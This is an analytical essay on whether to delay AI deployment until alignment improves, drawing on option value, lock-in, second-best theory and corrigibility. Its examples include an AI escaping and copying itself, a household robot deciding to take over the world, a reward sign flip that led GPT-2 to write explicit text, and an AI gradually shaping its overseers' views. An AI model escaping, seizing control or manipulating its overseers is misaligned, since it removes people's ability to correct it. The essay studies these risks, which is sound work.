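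*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that quasi-option value arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and delay brings information. Delay therefore gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

The best argument for waiting in AI has the same structure. It depends only on a mistake being impossible to undo and on there being a good chance of learning more before acting. It does not require that there be one correct alignment method, or that anyone ever prove a method safe.

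Suppose that a developer has a method with an 80% chance of being sound. A sound method is worth 1, and a flawed one does permanent damage that costs 10. Deploying now is worth

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2.

The developer can instead wait, which costs 0.3 and reveals whether the method is sound. It will then deploy a sound method and drop a flawed one, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Now suppose engineers can reverse the damage from a flaw, with a loss of 1. Deploying is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and waiting is still worth 0.5, so the developer should deploy. The table also shows what happens if the developer waits, learns nothing, and then does whatever looks best.

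| | Deploy now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent damage costing 10 | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 (then drop the method) |
| Damage reversible at a cost of 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 (then deploy it) |

Dropping the method immediately is worth 0. If the damage is permanent and the developer would learn nothing by waiting, they should therefore drop it without taking the loss that waiting brings.

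The information is worth 0.8 when the damage is permanent and 0.2 when it is reversible, while waiting loses 0.3 in both cases, so waiting is worthwhile only when the damage is permanent. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, use this distinction to answer a critic of the original result. Quasi-option value is never negative, but waiting can still be the wrong choice if it loses more than the information is worth. Arrow and Fisher had themselves written that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

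Most real cases lie between the two rows. If engineers can reverse the damage with probability *r*, and otherwise it is permanent, deploying does better than waiting only when *r* is above about 94%. The OECD chapter cites Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more of Costa Rica's forests but mattered much less than what the forests were worth. In the AI example, too, the result depends mostly on the estimated values, here the 80% and the 10, and nobody has measured either.

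### Where the information comes from

Waiting is less attractive if people can learn about a method only by using it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. The need to drill strengthens the case for some development. But biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were like the forest, and that even where learning does require development, one has to ask how much development people need to learn what they want to know.

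AI developers learn both from experiments on models they have not deployed and from limited use, as OpenAI did with its model for long-running tasks.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies adopting AI, adds a limited pilot to the choice between deploying and waiting. A pilot lets a company learn how the technology works in its own organisation while keeping the option to deploy later. In the example above, a pilot that reduced the payoff by 0.1 and revealed the truth would be worth 0.7, more than either alternative. But a flawed method might do its permanent damage during the pilot. If the chance of that were above 10%, the pilot would be worth less than waiting.

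The same paper cautions that a decision taken in stages counts as a real option only if its downside is bounded. A shop testing customer-service software can easily meet this condition, but a developer piloting an AI that might escape and copy itself cannot assume that keeping the pilot small will limit the harm.

Waiting can also give researchers time to make a method safer, but how much it helps depends on how productive they are. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) describes a regulator that promises both to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and to finish development within 30 months, so that no rival overtakes. To keep the risk within the limit, safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. A company that put all its computing power into safety would need about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would need about 34, and the regulator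 could not keep both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, so anyone who recommends waiting should explain why they expect the extra time to make the method safer.

### Values and institutions that become permanent

An AI could do lasting harm by making a flawed set of values or a bad government permanent, even if it killed no one and obeyed every order. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make this technically possible. In the past, rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and later generations reinterpreted the laws. An institution run by AI could keep exact copies of its original goals and check its decisions against them for millions of years or more.

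Suppose such an institution stores its founding rules in eleven places. Each copy has a 1% chance per year of becoming corrupted, independently of the others, and every year the institution restores damaged copies from the majority. A majority of the copies would be corrupted in the same year only about once in two billion years.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would be feasible, not what is likely. The institution would also have to be powerful enough to defeat anyone who wanted to change it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument about AI's importance because he had no in-depth technical report to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied more detail, but no society has come close to this kind of stability, so the evidence is still theoretical.

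Lock-in would also be a danger with a perfect alignment method. An institution that wants its AI to preserve the same goals for a million years needs very reliable alignment, so better methods would make lock-in easier. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that successfully aligning AI with society's present values could lock in moral blind spots, particularly about suffering. Waiting for a perfect method wouldn't prevent this if the developer then used it to enforce today's opinions forever. Lock-in therefore adds to Forethought's case for delaying irreversible decisions, but it is a much weaker reason to avoid using an AI that people can still redirect.

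A more ordinary kind of lock-in happens when people come to depend on a system. Hospitals, banks and power companies might rebuild their work around an AI until people would die if it were switched off. In the example above, deploying a method with reversible flaws stops being worthwhile once reversing them costs more than 1.5. If the cost starts at 1 and rises by 20% a year, it passes 1.5 after a little more than two years. Deploying would then make sense if faults usually appeared within a year, but not if they usually took three. Organisations can slow this rise by keeping older systems working and practising going without the AI, but they would have to keep paying for precautions they hoped never to use.

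### When an improvement makes things worse

Suppose a country's only paint factory pollutes a river. As a monopoly, it charges high prices, so people buy little paint and the factory produces little pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly, prices fall and sales rise, but the river gets dirtier. People might be worse off unless the government also does something about the pollution.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the general version of this problem in 1956, in their theory of the second best. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* states that if an economy violates two or more of the conditions for an ideal outcome, correcting one violation will not necessarily help, and adding another may help.

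Alignment has a similar problem when political safeguards are missing. A dictator who orders an AI to arrest his critics is more dangerous if the AI obeys perfectly than if it often misunderstands him. Making the AI more obedient therefore leaves the country worse off, even though it brings the AI closer to the ideal.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, describes another case in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and politicians can understand it, which makes them unlikely to deploy an AI until it is solved. Suppose researchers need five years to fix a legible fault and four years to find and fix an obscure one. The company will wait five years and release an AI with neither fault. If extra funding lets researchers fix the legible fault in two years, the company will release the AI with the obscure fault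 still in it. Dai concludes that solving legible problems can do harm, and that making obscure problems legible is almost as good as solving them.

In the online discussion, one reader distrusted any argument that people should avoid a good change because others will respond to it badly. Dai answered that the same reasoning would excuse work on making AI more powerful. Another reader doubted that legible problems stop leaders from deploying AI. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders will deploy an AI regardless of its known faults, fixing those faults is an improvement. Dai also records a reply, based on Christiano's views, that researchers may have to align today's models before they can learn how to solve the more obscure problems.

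The theory of the second best shows that improvements can backfire, not that they usually do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a condition under which moving towards an ideal is safe. If states of the world are described by the things that are valuable in themselves, and having more of each is always better, then the best reachable state is also the closest to the ideal. Obedience and a lack of known faults don't meet this condition because they are valuable mainly for what they lead to. Developers should therefore judge a change by its effect on the risk of catastrophe, taking into account how companies and governments will respond, and not just by how many features of an ideal system it achieves.

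### Near misses

Some writers fear that an almost aligned AI could be worse than one with no connection to human values. An AI that wanted only paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to create suffering, whereas one that cared about people in slightly the wrong way might fill the universe with people who suffer. Brian Tomasik develops this idea in an essay on near misses on his site, Reducing Suffering.

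In his simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value, but an error reverses its sign, so the AI works to produce whatever humans hate most. In a second example, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible. The AI slightly misunderstands happiness, and the minds it creates suffer from severe depression or anxiety.

Tomasik also gives a real case in which a small error did more harm than a large one would have. In 2016, staff on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked an aide whether an email telling the campaign's chairman to change his password was genuine. The aide meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

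For someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, even a tiny chance of a sign error could matter. Suppose an ordinary future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI built to reduce suffering could remove at most that millionth, while one with the sign of its goal reversed would create a million times as much suffering as the ordinary future. If a sign error were more likely than about one in a million, its expected harm would outweigh the benefit. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled opinion on whether its conclusion is right.

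He suggests that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment research advances, because it is close to zero if nobody tries to align AI and zero if alignment succeeds completely. But he doubts that near misses would cause more suffering overall than unaligned AI. An AI that had learned most of what people value might avoid creating the worst kinds of agony, while an AI that maximized paperclips would have no reason to avoid calculations that involved simulated minds in pain.

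*Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* raises the same worry. One reader of the essay asked for a more realistic example than Tomasik's two and doubted that developers would get such a result by doing 95% of the necessary research. But sign errors do happen. In 2019, while OpenAI was training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to write sexually explicit text, which the raters had scored very low. The researchers noticed when training finished and fixed the bug.

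That case was harmless because people could see the result and start again. A reversed sign in a sovereign AI might be the worst possible mistake, but in an AI that follows instructions, people would probably notice it at the first instruction. Near misses are therefore another reason not to hand control to a nearly aligned sovereign. The danger comes from deploying an AI when alignment research is only partly done, so near misses are not a good reason to stop that research halfway.

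### Good enough for the company

*Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, an early post by David Krueger, now an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, describes a household robot. It can fold towels and do other jobs that are hard to specify, but each second it has a one in 100 million chance of deciding to take over the world. It has about a 73% chance of getting through a year of safety tests, so it would probably look like a good product. On average, it would decide to take over after about three years. If a company sold a thousand of them, the first would decide to take over after about 28 hours on average.

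Krueger has also argued that a method can be good enough for a company long before it is good enough for the world. Suppose a company would gain $100 billion by deploying an AI and lose its whole value of $1 trillion in a catastrophe. On average, it benefits from deployment if the risk of catastrophe is below about 9%. Suppose also that the total benefit to everyone, including the company, is $1 trillion, and that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. If the public values each life at $1 million, the loss would be $8,000 trillion, so deployment is worthwhile for the world only if the risk is below about one in 8,000. A 1% risk would be well within the company's limit but about 80 times the world's. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) argues that other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

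Better alignment could make this worse at first. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot so poorly aligned that it broke things. *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who finds it encouraging that companies have to solve some alignment problems before they have anything to sell. The essay points out that they can then invest their profits in more powerful systems, for which the same methods may not be enough.

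Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, replies that competition to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. He is probably right, since customers don't want AI systems that ignore their instructions. But the incentive weakens once customers and investors are satisfied, and in the example above they are satisfied while the risk is still several percent.

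Economists' standard remedy for companies that do not bear all the harm they cause is outside regulation. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, and that companies will not adopt it at the right pace if they ignore some of the damage. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. Krueger's argument therefore supports having a regulator enforce a much stricter threshold than companies would choose, but it does not require the regulator to hold out for a perfect method.

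### When waiting is also irreversible

The OECD chapter uses global warming to show that acting and waiting can both have irreversible consequences. A government that builds sea walls and wind farms can't get its money back if the problem turns out to be small. But if it waits for better science, the planet may warm in ways that nobody can reverse.

Waiting for better alignment carries its own permanent risk because, as Bostrom warns, a pause might turn into a permanent ban. To add this risk to the worked example, suppose that the damage from a flaw would be permanent and that any attempt to wait has a 30% chance of becoming a permanent ban. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.26, which is still better than deploying. The chance of a permanent ban would have to exceed 62.5% before waiting became worse than dropping the method at once. A ban loses at most the value of a sound method,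 which is 1, while a flaw loses 10. Later generations could also repeal a ban, though other dangers might destroy humanity before they did. If the damage from a flaw were reversible, deploying would already be the better choice, and the risk of a ban would strengthen the case for it.

A pause also leaves existing AI systems in use. Gan separates the danger of moving to a stronger model, which stops during a pause, from the danger of keeping the current one in use, which continues every month. Slower development therefore reduces the total danger only if safety research offsets the danger added by the extra months.

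Computing power may also keep growing during a pause, which can create an overhang of unused capacity that makes progress abrupt when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power quadruples in a year, and quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the research speed. A company that paused for a year and then resumed its old practices would at first advance twice as fast as before. People would have less time to notice faults, which could undo part of what the pause had achieved.

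The same growth can make the pause more useful if the rules continue afterwards. After a year's pause, the company could match its original pace of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put most of the difference into safety. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan takes the dangers in this scenario from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages are not measurements. But they show that an overhang is a much weaker argument against a pause when governments can also limit what companies do after it ends.

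### Whether correctable AI is enough

A corrigible AI avoids permanent mistakes only if its overseer corrects them. Christiano expected a roughly corrigible AI to help its overseer correct the AI's errors. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai asks what happens to the overseer's own errors.

He treats the overseer and the AI as a single agent, whose values may be a distorted version of what the overseer would want on reflection. The overseer may give too much weight to a religion or ideology of the day. People may avoid arguments against their beliefs, admire moral certainty, or choose advisers who flatter them, and these habits stop them from noticing that they are wrong. They may also make innocent mistakes about unfamiliar things, such as which changes to their minds are safe or which messages an AI has designed to persuade them. A corrigible AI that understood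 such a person perfectly would help them act on all these mistakes.

Dai concludes that corrigibility is safe only if human values tend to correct themselves too. But if they do, an AI that tried to learn human values directly would also have room for error, and corrigibility would lose some of its advantage. He doesn't claim to know whether human values tend to correct themselves.

One reader thought they probably do if people are careful, because general principles of good reasoning are harder to get wrong than particular values, and good principles help expose other mistakes. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful. He estimated, generously, that the equivalent of three people were working full time on how AI should handle these questions.

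Another reader argued that flawed values are an existential danger only if they become permanent, and that corrigibility makes this less likely because it does not lock in the AI's best guess. Dai objected that an overseer who dislikes criticism could use a perfectly obedient AI to silence the critics, leaving nobody to ask for a correction. He thought an AI that learned values directly might sometimes be safer, because people could inspect what it had learned about their habits of thought and be alarmed.

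A third reader described a slower failure, in which an AI and its overseers take many small steps over several generations. People approve of each step at the time, but the final result would horrify people today. It would be hard to tell whether the later generations were wiser or the AI had shaped their opinions until they could no longer see the problem.

Waiting would not remove this difficulty, because the people who ended the pause would have the same habits as the people who began it. In his November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai suggests that future AI advisers might understand the problems he has failed to explain to people. Those advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and he thinks this need is also neglected. An obedient AI would not be enough, since its overseers would also need to want advice they might not like.

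Dai's doubt is a reason to divide the power to correct an AI among many people who disagree. One overseer's blind spot could then go uncorrected only if most of the others shared it. This would not help with mistakes that nearly everyone makes. The best protection against those may be to leave the largest decisions open for as long as possible. People can do that while using a correctable AI, provided none of them can use it to settle those decisions for everyone else.
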